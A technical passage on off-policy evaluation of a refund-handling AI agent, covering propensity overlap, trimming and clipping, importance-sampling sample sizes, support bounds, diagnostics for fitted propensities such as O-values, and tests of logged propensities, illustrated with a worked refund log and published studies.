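An action with a propensity of 0.999 is easy to evaluate. If the target policy always takes it, the weight is about 1.001 and the factor 1/p − 1 is about 0.001. The alternatives are harder to evaluate because they share the remaining 0.001 of probability. A single alternative has a factor of 999, and nineteen equally likely ones have a factor of about 19,000 each.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) points out that some questions need overlap on one side only, even in the classical comparison of two treatments. To estimate the effect on the people who received the treatment, an investigator needs untreated people to compare them with, so only scores near one are a problem.

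Whether a propensity near zero or one helps an evaluation depends on the target policy. A refund propensity of 0.999 is ideal for evaluating a revision that pays every refund but almost useless for evaluating one that escalates every case. A high count of refund propensities above 0.95 therefore makes the first revision easier to evaluate and the second harder.

### Trimming and what it does to the claim

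Researchers often drop records with extreme propensities. In *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) worked out which cutoff gives the most precise comparison of two treatments. An earlier version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), has the details.

If outcomes vary equally under both treatments, a person with propensity score e adds variance in proportion to k = 1/e + 1/(1 − e), which equals 1/(e(1 − e)). The variance of the whole comparison is proportional to the sum of k over the people kept, divided by the square of their number. Dropping someone takes one k out of the sum but also shrinks the number below it, which counts twice because of the square. So it pays to drop people only if their k is more than twice the average. The best rule keeps scores between α and 1 − α, where

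1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among the people kept.

If nobody's k exceeds twice the average, the rule keeps everyone.

In the log of 10,000 refund requests, k is 4 for routine requests, 21 for disputed ones and 1,001 for large amounts. The average is 15.5, so the requests for large amounts are dropped because their k is more than twice that. This lowers the average to about 5.6. The disputed requests are now above twice the average, so they are dropped too. Only the 9,000 routine requests remain, with a cutoff α of about 0.146, and the variance falls by a factor of 3.5.

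Crump and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, dropping everyone with an estimated score outside 0.1 to 0.9. They compared this rule with the optimal cutoff for a range of bell-shaped, flat and U-shaped score distributions, and the variance under the rule was never more than 4% above the minimum. A cutoff of 0.01 could give a considerably higher variance. In the refund log, a cutoff of 0.1 selects the same requests as the optimal one, while 0.01 would keep the disputed requests and leave the variance 26% higher.

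Trimming extreme propensities narrows the group that the estimate describes. In a well-known dataset on a job-training program, the optimal rule of Crump and colleagues keeps 312 of 2,675 people and reduces the variance by a factor of 160,000, but the estimate applies only to those 312. They justify this partly by the gain in precision and partly because the rule doesn't use outcomes, so nobody can use it to pick a convenient answer. They also present the trimmed estimate as an addition to the original one. For the company, the trimmed estimate would cover only routine requests, although 35% of the additional refunds that the revised agent would pay are for disputed requests or large amounts. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes the temptation to settle for a parameter that is easier to estimate than the one of interest.

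The 0.1 rule also does not depend on the target policy, because it comes from a comparison of treating everybody with treating nobody. For an agent, a better version would replace k with the second moment of the ratio, assuming squared outcomes are of similar size across states. The second moments for the three types of request are 1.04, 5.26 and 810, so this version again keeps only the routine ones. But if the revised agent handled large amounts exactly as the old one does, the second moment for them would be 1 and this version would keep them, while a cutoff of 0.1 would still discard them.

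Some analysts trim records but still report the result as if it covered everyone, which can be badly misleading. Ma and colleagues tested this for *doubly robust* estimators, which combine propensity weights with a model of the outcome and should be accurate in large samples if either part is right. In their simulations, the propensity model was right, the outcome model was wrong and the true effect was zero. Without trimming, 94% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. This fell to 71% with a cutoff of 0.05 and 34% with a cutoff of 0.10. The correct weights could no longer make up for the wrong outcome model because trimming had removed the records needed to do so.

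They correct for this by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the contributions of records near the boundary and using it to add back what trimming removed. This brought coverage back to 94% or 95%. In an application to retirement saving, two records with weights of about 31 and 98 had turned the estimated effect into a loss of $13,042, and the corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864. The method relies on contributions changing smoothly as the propensity approaches its limit. That may be a poor assumption for an agent whose rarest refunds, such as those for large amounts, are a different kind of case from the rest.

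*Clipping* is a gentler alternative that keeps every record but raises any propensity below a minimum to that minimum. Li and colleagues recommend it when a system can't guarantee a minimum propensity, and say that it may introduce a small bias. The bias would be large in the refund log, where a minimum of 0.01 would cut the weight of a large refund from 900 to 90. The expected estimate of harmful large refunds would then be 4.5, when the true number is 45. Since harm is never negative, clipping can only lower an estimated harm rate.

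The company could also change the policy it evaluates. *DOLCE* (2025) describes a line of work on incremental interventions, which shift the behavior policy's propensities instead of replacing them. Doubling the odds of a refund, for instance, would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.67, from 0.05 to 0.095 and from 0.001 to 0.002. No weight can exceed 2, and an action with a propensity of zero stays at zero. This revision may be sensible to deploy, but the company would learn little from its harm rate about the revision it first had in mind.

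### When the state is a whole transcript

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tension between the two main requirements of observational studies. Knowing more about each person makes it easier to believe that there are no hidden causes, but it also makes the treatment more predictable, which pushes propensities toward zero and one.

D'Amour and colleagues show how quickly this happens. They study *strict overlap*, the condition that every propensity lies between some floor η and 1 − η. Without it, or some assumption about the outcomes, investigators lose the usual guarantee that errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. With many features, strict overlap forces the treated and untreated groups to look almost the same on average. For groups of equal size and d uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, the average difference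 between the group means can be at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √d.

With a floor of 0.1, the numerator is about 2.67, so the average difference can be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000.

The reason is that weak clues add up. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how different two distributions are, as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For groups of equal size and a floor of 0.1, strict overlap limits the total divergence to about 1.76, however many features there are. If a phrase occurs in 57% of the conversations that end in a refund and in 50% of the others, it adds about 0.01 to the divergence, so around 180 independent clues of this strength reach the limit. With more clues than that, some conversations must have refund propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

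A long transcript could easily have several hundred such clues. Many will be correlated, though, and the limit on the group means need not tighten if a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. The number of words in a transcript therefore does not directly measure the problem. Logging more decisions would not fix it either, because the result is about the true propensities, which do not depend on sample size.

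A more direct check is how accurately a classifier can predict the action. Under strict overlap with floor η, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. If a classifier predicts from the transcript whether the agent will pay, and is right in 97% of new cases, the floor is at most 0.03. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most the best possible classifier's error rate divided by 0.1. At 97% accuracy, trimming to that range would discard at least 70% of the log.

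Deliberate randomization avoids these problems. If the system gives both payment and escalation a probability of at least 0.05 in every state, strict overlap holds with that bound, however long the transcript is. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action has propensities of exactly zero and one, so overlap fails.

Leaving features out can also help. D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information that predicts the treatment, provided the comparison stays free of confounding. Suppose an agent paid every refund request with an even ticket number and escalated the rest. The refund propensity is always 0 or 1 given the ticket number, but 0.5 without it. Dropping the ticket number does no harm if it is unrelated to fraud and the target policy does not use it. It is much harder to know which parts of a real transcript are irrelevant.

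### Products over a trajectory

If the steps of a trajectory are independent, the second moment of its ratio is the product of the second moments at each step. Even a modest difference between policies can then have a large effect. For example, if the behavior policy takes each of two actions half the time and the target policy takes them 66% and 34% of the time, the second moment is about 1.1 per step. Over 50 steps it grows to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so 10,000 logged trajectories would be only about as informative as 85 trajectories from the target policy.

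| Second moment per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.04 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 50.5 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 |

An agent's steps are rarely independent, since its early actions affect the states it meets later, but the calculation still gives bounds. If the per-step second moment is at least 1.1 in every state, the second moment after 50 steps is at least 1.1^50, or about 117, and the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, contrast this exponential growth with single decisions, for which they consider importance weighting the most competitive approach.

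Propensities near one also cause problems over many steps. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the old agent takes with probability 0.9. Only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of 50-step trajectories follow the target policy throughout, and each has a weight of about 194. Long trajectories are usable only if the per-step propensity is much closer to one, such as 0.999, where 95% of 50-step trajectories follow the target policy to the end.

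### How many records are enough

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution from weighted draws from another, and the inverse-propensity estimate is one example. For outcomes with known upper and lower limits, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the required number of records to the second moment of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. This number is safe but can be far larger than necessary, because squaring gives the rarest and largest ratios so much influence.

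Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of trajectories needed is often closer to eᴸ, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the behavior distribution. For an agent, L is the average logarithm of the ratio over trajectories the target policy would produce. If the logarithm typically varies by s around this average, somewhat more than eᴸ⁺ˢ logged trajectories are enough, and far fewer than eᴸ⁻ˢ are not.

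One of their examples amounts to 100 independent yes-or-no choices, with a 50% chance of yes under the behavior policy and 70% under the target policy. The second moment is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, while eᴸ is about 3,700. Here s is 3.9, so eᴸ⁻ˢ is about 80 and eᴸ⁺ˢ is about 180,000, and the theorem gives an order of magnitude at best.

The two answers differ because they are based on different measures of error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains that the average squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate. A few logs that produce very large errors dominate the first average but hardly affect the second.

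The short formula is misleading when a few decisions have very large ratios and the rest do not. For single decisions in the refund log, L is 0.15 and eᴸ is about 1.2, so by this formula two records would be enough. The full theorem has another term, which depends on how often the target policy makes decisions with ratios far above eᴸ. With 10,000 records, these are its large refunds, which make up 0.9% of its decisions. The theorem then bounds the average error at about 0.29 for outcomes between 0 and 1, which is too large to be useful for a harm rate of a few percent. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) likewise notes that the theorems are more precise than the threshold in the original abstract.

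Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate result for rare events, where the aim is a small relative error. In this result, L compares the behavior distribution with only the target policy's harmful cases. If large refunds are the only source of harm and half go to fraudsters, the old agent issues a harmful refund in 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 of its decisions, or five in a million. Because all these cases have the same ratio, eᴸ is one divided by that probability, or 200,000 requests. A precise estimate would need several times as many.

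### Why the estimated variance can look reassuring

Analysts usually estimate the variance from the same log they use to estimate the harm rate, but the records that cause most of the variance are the ones most likely to be missing from it. In the refund log, the estimated number of harmful large refunds has a true standard error of about 200. About 95% of such logs contain no harmful large refunds, and in those logs both this estimate and its estimated standard error are zero.

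Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this weakness is general. For any tolerance, there is a log length by which the estimated variance has very probably fallen below that tolerance at least once, and this length is the same for every pair of policies. A test of convergence should not behave this way, because very different policies need much longer logs than similar ones. The theorem is mainly a proof of principle, since its limit on the log length for a tolerance of 0.1 has more than 300 digits. They do not prove this for the more common version, which divides by the sum of the weights, but in their example of 100 choices, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small up to a million records and is a misleading measure of the actual error.

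They suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaging that share over many simulated logs, and trusting the estimate if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. A company with recorded propensities could do this, since it can redraw the actions in its logged states without knowing their outcomes. In their example, this measure correctly shows that small samples are inadequate. They also give a case where it fails, in which nearly every record has a weight of one half and a very rare one has an enormous weight. The refund log is similar. When a simulated log has no large refund, its largest weight is only 10 out of a total of 9,910. The average share across all simulated logs, including those with large refunds, is about 0.009, so the log passes.

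### Bounds for decisions without support

No log of realistic length will fill some gaps, but the company can still report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target policy's average outcome into a supported part, which the log can estimate, and an unsupported part, which it can't. Let m be the share of the target policy's decisions that have no support. To find it, the company adds up the target's probabilities for unsupported actions over the logged states and divides by the number of states. If harm lies between 0 and 1, then

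supported part ≤ harm rate ≤ supported part + m.

Without further assumptions, nobody can narrow this range, because the log would look the same whether all or none of the unsupported decisions were harmful. Sampling error in the supported part adds to this uncertainty.

If the company treats the revised agent's 90 large refunds as unsupported, m is 0.9%. If the supported part is estimated from the log at 1.5%, the harm rate is between 1.5% and 2.4%. That range may well be narrow enough for a decision, particularly if the company would accept 2.4%. The range is much less helpful when m is large. In the example of the agent that never paid without a receipt and the revision that would pay 40% of the time, the range is 0.6% to 40.6%, and the true rate is 8.6%.

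Sachdeva and colleagues call m the "support divergence" and show how ignoring it can mislead a company choosing a policy. The inverse-propensity estimate counts every unsupported decision as zero harm, the best possible outcome. A company that picks the policy with the lowest estimated harm will therefore tend to favor policies that make decisions absent from the log. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, restated in terms of harm, a policy with a true harm rate of 70% can beat one with 10% if 60% of the first policy's decisions have no support, even with an infinitely long log. Comparing the upper ends of the ranges avoids this mistake. They also had particular success when they considered only policies with a small m.

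One can also estimate m without knowing the logging policy's formula, because the weights average 1 − m. In a typical refund log, the mean weight is 0.991, and the shortfall of 0.009 equals the share of large refunds. But the mean weight varies by about 0.0065 from log to log by chance, so a shortfall this small would be easy to dismiss. When the company knows which actions lack support, adding up the target policy's probabilities for those actions is more reliable.

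Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that harm rates change gradually between similar states. Suppose the log has plenty of refunds up to $500, one in five $500 refunds goes to a fraudster, and the harm rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per $100. The rate at $700 must then be between 10% and 30%. If all 90 large refunds are for $700, they add between 0.09 and 0.27 percentage points to the overall harm rate, instead of between 0 and 0.9.

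The log can't be used to check whether the 5 points per $100 holds beyond the last supported amount, so Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how much the answer depends on them. The assumption may fail for fraud, because fraudsters have reason to concentrate on large amounts. If half of the large refunds go to them, the true addition is 0.45 points, well outside the narrower range.

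## Simulations with estimated propensities

The calculations so far used the behavior policy's true probabilities. When a log lacks them, the analyst fits a model that predicts the logged action from the state, and plots its predictions instead. In *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020) explain that such predictions can come close to 0 or 1 because some people cannot receive one of the treatments, because the sample is small, or because the model is wrong. Only the first is a gap in the behavior policy, but all three can look the same in a plot.

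### How the fitted model shapes the plot

The agent granted 4,545 refunds in the log of 10,000 requests where it paid no large amounts. A model that ignores the state therefore predicts a refund probability of about 0.45 for every request. The overlap plot is then a single spike near the middle of the axis, which looks like perfect overlap.

A model can also fit the log too closely. If the ticket number is one of its inputs, a flexible model can memorize which tickets the agent refunded. It then predicts 1 for every refund and 0 for every escalation, so the plot has a pile at each end and nothing in between, even though the true probability of a refund for routine requests is 0.5. An ordinary linear model with more than half as many features as there are records can usually separate the actions too, even if they were chosen by coin flip. A log of 1,500 conversations, each summarized by 1,000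 numbers, easily meets that condition.

The usual statistics do not reliably reveal the flaws in either model. Suppose 9 of the 45 logged refunds for disputed requests were harmful. The revised agent would pay 450 such refunds, so the correct estimate is 90 harmful ones.

| Propensities used | Mean weight | Effective sample size | Estimated harmful refunds, disputed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.99 | 6,970 | 90 |
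| Model that ignores the state | 1.01 | 9,230 | 9.9 |
| Model that memorizes the log | 0.50 | 9,590 | 4.5 |

The true propensities have the lowest effective sample size of the three. The memorizing model gives every logged action a propensity of 1, so no weight can exceed 1, and only the mean weight of 0.50 shows that something is wrong. The model that ignores the state passes both checks. In a master's thesis, *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, Hofstede (2026) developed a version of the effective sample size for comparing treatments and found that it too fails to detect severe gaps or wrong propensity models.

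Analysts can catch memorization fairly easily by fitting the model on one part of the log and predicting the rest. If the piles at 0 and 1 come from memorized ticket numbers, the predictions for new tickets will often be wrong. If the predictions are still nearly always right, the agent really is that predictable. This check does not detect the model that ignores the state, because that model also predicts 0.45 for new requests, which matches the average.

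### Variables that predict only the action

As with the even and odd ticket numbers earlier, adding a variable to the model can make the plot look worse without improving the estimate. Suppose the company runs two versions of the old agent and assigns each request to one of them at random. Version A pays disputed requests with probability 0.09 and version B with probability 0.01, so the overall probability is 0.05. The version helps predict the action but is unrelated to fraud.

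If the model leaves out the version, every disputed refund has a weight of 10. If the model includes it, the weight is about 5.6 for refunds by version A and 50 for refunds by version B, and the expected squared weight for disputed requests rises from 5.26 to about 14.2. Both estimates are unbiased, provided the revised agent's choices do not depend on the old version, but the estimate that includes the version is less precise.

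An analyst who picks variables by how well they predict the action will include the version. But whether a request is disputed has to stay in the model, because it also affects the risk of fraud.

### Calibration near zero

A model is *calibrated* if, when it predicts a probability of 3%, the agent takes the action about 3% of the time. Suppose the true refund probability is 0.01 in 10,000 similar states, the model estimates 0.03, and the revised agent would give a refund with probability 0.3. The log has about 100 refunds. Each should have a weight of 30 but gets a weight of 10, so if 20 of them are harmful, the estimate is 200 harmful refunds when it should be 600.

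The same error makes the log look more informative than it is. The effective sample size rises from about 1,050 to about 4,380, and a cutoff of 0.02 flags none of these states when it should flag all of them.

Such errors barely change overall measures of fit. By the logarithmic score, a common measure of how well a model predicts, estimating 0.03 for a true 0.01 is about as bad as estimating 0.57 for a true 0.5. But the first error cuts the weight by two thirds and the second by only 12%.

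A more direct check is to group decisions with similar predictions and count the actions. Among 500 decisions, there should be about 15 refunds if the probability is 3% and about 5 if it is 1%, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two apart. Distinguishing 0.3% from 0.1% takes about 5,000 decisions, but the refund log has only 100 requests for large amounts.

A gap can stay hidden even when the model is well calibrated. The model that ignores the state is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 45% and the agent pays 45% of the time. A model that predicts 4.5% for both disputed and large-amount requests is also calibrated, because the agent paid 45 of those 1,000 requests. But it plots the large-amount requests at 0.045, when they should be at 0.001.

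### Simulations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, researchers can compare estimates based on fitted propensities with the true answer. In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 datasets of 2,000 people each. The probability of treatment depended on two yes-or-no characteristics, two correlated continuous ones, and the squares and product of the continuous ones. Multiplying the coefficients by five turned good overlap into poor overlap. The researchers took the true effects from a separate simulated population of ten million people.

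They estimated the propensities with the correct model, with a model that left out the squares and the product, and with an ensemble of several models. They checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, and treated anything between 93.7% and 96.4% as consistent with the intended 95%.

Under poor overlap, the intervals for the effect of treating everybody rather than nobody failed this test even with the right propensity model, as did the intervals for effects on only the treated or only the untreated. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extreme weights. Methods that trimmed, capped or otherwise changed the weights had coverage near 95% with the right model. With the incomplete model or the ensemble, most intervals failed, mainly because the estimates were biased.

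The ensemble did better than the incomplete model in several cases but did not fully remove the bias, even though, according to Liu and colleagues, the right model was one of its candidates. This may be because an ensemble chooses and combines models by their overall predictive accuracy, which errors in propensities near zero barely affect.

The most stable results came from *overlap weights* and two similar methods, which give each person less influence the closer their propensity is to 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues also found in simulations that these methods had less bias and better coverage than inverse-propensity weights, including when the propensity model was wrong. Part of the gain comes from estimating the effect for a different population, as with trimming. Overlap weights count each state in proportion to e(1 − e), where e is the propensity. In the refund log, routine requests would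 get about 98% of the total weight and large amounts about 0.004%.

A support check can work without a propensity model. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, propose one for continuous treatments such as drug doses. For each person, they replace the actual dose with the planned one and look for real records close to that combination of person and dose. An exact match counts as one, and more distant records count for less. The sum is the person's number of "effective data points". In their simulation, a record whose dose differs by 0.15 counts as half, so under their bell-shaped weighting a record that differs by 0.3 counts as a sixteenth.

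Ring and Schomaker simulated 350 people, about 30% of whom belonged to a group that tends to receive higher doses. In the first setting, the average doses in the two groups were 0.45 and 0.66, and the ranges overlapped widely. In the second, the averages were 0.26 and 0.81, and the ranges barely met. In the third, the averages were 0.18 and 0.82, with a gap between the ranges. The outcome depended on the group and on a curved function of the dose. Ring and Schomaker then plotted the true dose-response curve with two estimates of it, one from a model of the outcome alone and one from a doubly robust method.

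With wide overlap, both estimates were close to the truth except near the ends of the dose range. They did well even around a dose of 0.25, where only one group had data. Ring and Schomaker attribute this to luck, because the curve happened to continue in the same direction. When the ranges barely met, the outcome model was still accurate because its assumptions matched the truth, but the doubly robust estimate was inaccurate. When there was a gap, both were far from the truth. The diagnostic showed poor support across the whole dose range in the last two settings, so low support was a good warning of risk but did not reliably predict bias.

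The simulation also included a rule that changed a person's dose only if the new dose stayed within the range observed in that person's group. Support for this rule was high even in the setting with a gap. The estimates deviated somewhat from the true curve, but the curve stayed within the confidence bounds.

This diagnostic avoids fitting propensities, but the analyst has to decide how close records must be to count as close, and that choice affects the result much as a model would. Ring and Schomaker also warn that with 100 variables there may be no close records. That would be a serious limitation for an agent whose state is a whole conversation.

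### The parametric bootstrap

Petersen and coauthors proposed a way to run such a simulation on one's own data in *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption* (2012). The *parametric bootstrap* has four steps:

1. Fit a model of the actions and a model of the outcomes to the real log.
2. Use the two models to simulate many new logs of the same size.
3. Apply the chosen estimator to each simulated log.
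4. Compare the average estimate with the true value in the simulated world, which the fitted models determine.

The difference is an estimate of the bias. Ring and Schomaker call this estimate optimistic and not always accurate, and see it mainly as a warning sign. It also covers only one estimator at a time, so it does not show whether the problem lies in the estimator or in the data.

The refund log shows why a simulation with fitted propensities can be too optimistic. Suppose the fitted model gives large-amount refunds a propensity of 0.01, ten times the true value. The simulated logs then contain one large refund each on average, with a weight of 90, so the estimates average out to the right value for the simulation and the bootstrap shows no bias. But on real logs, a fitted propensity of 0.01 has the same effect as clipping at 0.01, and the estimate averages only a tenth of the 45 harmful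 large refunds.

If the model instead gives these refunds a propensity of zero, no simulated log contains any, and the bootstrap does show a bias. The size of that bias depends on the outcome model, which was fitted without any large refunds. If the outcome model applies the 20% harm rate of disputed refunds to the 90 large ones, the bootstrap shows a bias of 18 missed harmful refunds, although the estimator actually misses all 45.

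### The case against judging overlap by eye

Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, argue that histograms of estimated propensities are a weak check of overlap because the result depends heavily on the model and the plot gives no proper measure of uncertainty. They focus on strict overlap and ask what the highest lower bound on all the true propensities is. In the refund log, that bound is 0.001.

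The most extreme fitted propensity is the obvious estimate of the floor, but it can be inaccurate. A few unusual states can determine the true floor, and a model that fits the data well on average can still be wrong about those states. Noise also makes some fitted values too extreme, and taking the most extreme one selects for that noise.

Lei and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulations of 1,000 datasets each. In one, each dataset has 1,000 records and 50 irrelevant features, and the actions are coin flips, so every true propensity is 0.5. Ordinary logistic regression fits some of the noise, and by a rough calculation its most extreme predictions should be around 0.18 and 0.82. The plot would show moderate variation in the propensities even though the true values are all the same.

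The other simulation has 500 records and 1,000 features, ten of which matter. In a typical sample, the true propensities should range from roughly 0.04 to 0.96. The analyst uses a common version of logistic regression that shrinks coefficients toward zero to avoid fitting noise. This also pulls the predictions toward the middle, so overlap looks much better than it is. In both simulations the true propensities follow the form the model assumes, so choosing the right kind of model is not enough to show overlap accurately.

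### O-values, step by step

Lei and colleagues propose the *O-value* as an alternative. It is an upper confidence bound on the floor, so an O-value of 0.04 at 95% confidence is strong evidence that some true propensities are at or below 0.04, or at or above 0.96. For two actions, the calculation works like this:

1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. Train any classifier on the first part to predict the action from the state.
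3. Use it to score every decision in the second part.
4. Look at a group of decisions with low or high scores and count how often the agent took the action. The expected rate is an average of true propensities, so it cannot be below the floor or above 1 minus the floor.
5. Add a margin for sampling error and convert the result into a bound on the floor.

Splitting the log prevents memorized actions from affecting the result. A poor classifier makes the test weaker, but the bound is still valid. It groups states with high and low propensities together, so the rates in the groups are less extreme and the bound is higher.

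Suppose the second part of the refund log has 5,000 requests and the classifier's scores equal the true propensities. The 500 disputed and large-amount requests have the lowest scores, and the agent paid about 4.5% of them (22 or 23 requests). Without sampling error, this would show that the floor is at most 0.045.

One version of the O-value compares how common low scores are among refunds and among escalations. Here the 500 requests include about 17.5% of all escalations but only 1.0% of all refunds. The simplest margin in the paper is about 3 percentage points for each figure. Subtracting it from the first and adding it to the second leaves 14.7% and 4.1%, a ratio of about 3.6. If π is the overall share of refunds, here 0.4545, the bound is

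π / (π + (1 − π) × ratio) = 0.4545 / (0.4545 + 0.5455 × 3.6), or about 0.19.

The company can therefore reject a floor of 0.2 but not one of 0.1, although the true floor is 0.001. The sharper margins that Lei and colleagues also derive should lower the bound, but the second part of the log has only 50 large-amount requests, which limits how far the bound can fall. Even if the agent paid none of them, the true refund rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%.

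Another version of the O-value uses the limit on classifier accuracy from D'Amour and colleagues. The bound is 1 minus the accuracy, plus a margin for sampling error. In this log, the best possible classifier is right only 54.5% of the time, because the actions on routine requests are coin flips. The bound is therefore at least 0.455, which is practically useless. Accuracy is an average over all states, so a few extreme states hardly affect it.

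A high O-value shows only that this log and this classifier did not expose a problem. It can never confirm overlap, and 0.5 is a valid O-value for any data. Lei and colleagues point out that no method could give a useful guarantee in both directions without further assumptions, because extreme propensities might occur only in states too rare to appear in the log. Even coarse states take a lot of data to cover. In an example by Hofstede, observing both treatments in every combination of seven characteristics, each with two to five categories, requires at least 8,640 records.

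Lei and colleagues tested O-values on simulated data with a true floor of 0.1, using 10, 30 or 100 features and samples of at least 200 people. They generated 50 datasets for each setting. A valid 95% bound should fall below 0.1 in at most 5% of cases, and the exact versions met this standard. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, gave considerably tighter bounds than a random forest.

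Lei and colleagues also applied the method to the job-training data that Crump and colleagues had trimmed. The O-value was about 0.018. Only 185 of the 2,675 people received the training, so even a randomized experiment with the same group sizes would have had a floor of 0.069. Their comparison of the two figures suggests that poor overlap loses at least 75% of the information such an experiment would have provided. For the control group from the real randomized experiment, the O-value was 0.48, which showed no sign of a problem.

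This test assumes independent records, but the steps of one conversation depend on each other, so the company should use only one decision from each conversation. It should also choose the version of the test that matches the target policy. If the revised agent always pays, the matching version is the one-sided bound for propensities near zero, which Lei and colleagues also provide.

### The plot as a first screen

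Defenders of overlap plots can reply that a plot takes little work and is only meant as a first check. It requires one fitted model and, like the trimming rule of Crump and colleagues, uses no outcomes. On a poster about O-values, Lei and colleagues themselves say that informal comparisons of estimated propensities are useful but lack statistical guarantees. Liu and colleagues know of no formal test that distinguishes structural from practical gaps, and recommend using subject knowledge together with plots.

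Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a study of smoking and blood lead in 3,340 people, 679 of them smokers. The plot showed that some smokers had fitted propensities near zero, so they used overlap weights, which raised the effective sample size among smokers from 198 to 622. The estimated effect was 0.84 micrograms per deciliter. Ordinary inverse-propensity weights gave a very similar estimate with a slightly wider interval, so the change of weights made little difference here, although it was reasonable and easy to make.

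The simulations give the defenders only partial support. False alarms, such as those with the coin flips or the outcome model that was accurate despite poor support, are tolerable in a first screen because they only create some extra work. Missed problems are worse, and they can occur whenever the propensity model is too simple or shrinks its predictions too strongly. A plot that looks good is therefore only weak evidence of overlap, although one that looks bad is still a good reason to investigate.

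Plotting predictions for new cases and from several different models would catch some of these errors. Lei and colleagues suggest another check, comparing the O-value with the most extreme fitted propensity. If the O-value is much lower, the propensity model is wrong. In the refund log, the model with a single spike at 0.45 would fail this check because a good classifier gives an O-value of about 0.19. But the model that gives both disputed and large-amount requests a propensity of 0.045 would pass.

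## Logs of randomized systems with recorded propensities

When a system chooses its actions at random and records the probabilities, the analyst doesn't have to fit a propensity model. But the recorded probabilities can still be wrong, and the rarest actions can be missing from the log. Search and advertising companies encountered both problems in the 2010s.

### Two tests of the recorded numbers

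Li and colleagues studied the spelling correction component of a commercial search engine. A user who types "CCN" may want "CNN" or "CCN", so the component can send several candidate versions of a query to the engine. For a week in late 2013, over about 15 million impressions, it always sent the top candidate and chose at random whether to send each of the others. A formula gave candidates with better scores a higher probability of being sent and kept each probability between 0.1 and 0.9. But an action here is the whole set of candidates sent. If the draws were independent, a set that required three outcomes with probability 0.1 each could still have a propensity of 0.001.

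Li and colleagues call checking the propensities one of the most critical steps of offline evaluation, and they used two statistical tests. The *arithmetic-mean test* adds up the recorded propensities of one action over all decisions and compares the sum with the number of times the system took that action. The *harmonic-mean test* gives each decision the value 1/p if the system took the action and 1/(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the action's recorded propensity. If the records are right, the expected value is

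p × 1/p + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 2.

In the earlier example, the agent paid 100 of 1,000 customers without a receipt. A faulty log might record the propensity to pay as 0.05 when the true value was 0.1. The arithmetic-mean test then compares the 100 actual payments with the 50 expected at 0.05. The harmonic-mean test averages 100 values of 20 and 900 values of about 1.05, which gives 2.95. If 0.05 were right, chance would typically move the count by about 7 and the average by about 0.13, so both tests clearly reject the log.

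The two tests can disagree when errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 requests have a refund probability of 0.1, another 1,000 have a probability of 0.3, and the agent pays 400 refunds in total:

| What the log records | Refunds expected from the log | Harmonic-mean test |
|---|---|---|
| The true values | 400 | 2.00 |
| The two values swapped | 400 | 2.70 |
| 0.2 for every request | 400 | 2.00 |

The arithmetic-mean test misses both errors, and the harmonic-mean test catches only the swap. A log that stores 0.2 for every request passes both tests, even though it gives refunds in the first group half the weight they should have. Testing each group separately would reveal the error, because at 0.2 the first group should have 200 refunds, but it has only 100.

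Li and colleagues caution that such tests detect only some problems, although they did find faults in earlier rounds of the team's own data collection. The tests are weakest for rare actions. If the agent refunded large amounts with probability 0.01 but the log recorded 0.001, there would be no refunds among the 100 large-amount requests 37% of the time, and the tests would then miss the error.

*Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (Saco, 2026) applies the calibration check described earlier for fitted propensities to recorded ones. The check would catch the swapped values but miss the log with 0.2 everywhere. That log has only one group, and the agent did pay 20% of it, so the recorded propensity matches the observed rate. Saco likewise says that such checks can find serious errors but cannot certify that the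 logging is correct.

Saco studies experiments that change their probabilities as results come in, and requires the log to record the probability used in the random draw, after any adjustments. If the agent's model assigns a refund probability of 0.001 and a rule then raises it to 0.01 before the draw, the log must contain 0.01. The agent then pays more large refunds, each with a weight of 90, and the estimate remains unbiased. Raising only the recorded probability after the draw would be clipping, which biases the estimate.

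### Recording the random seed

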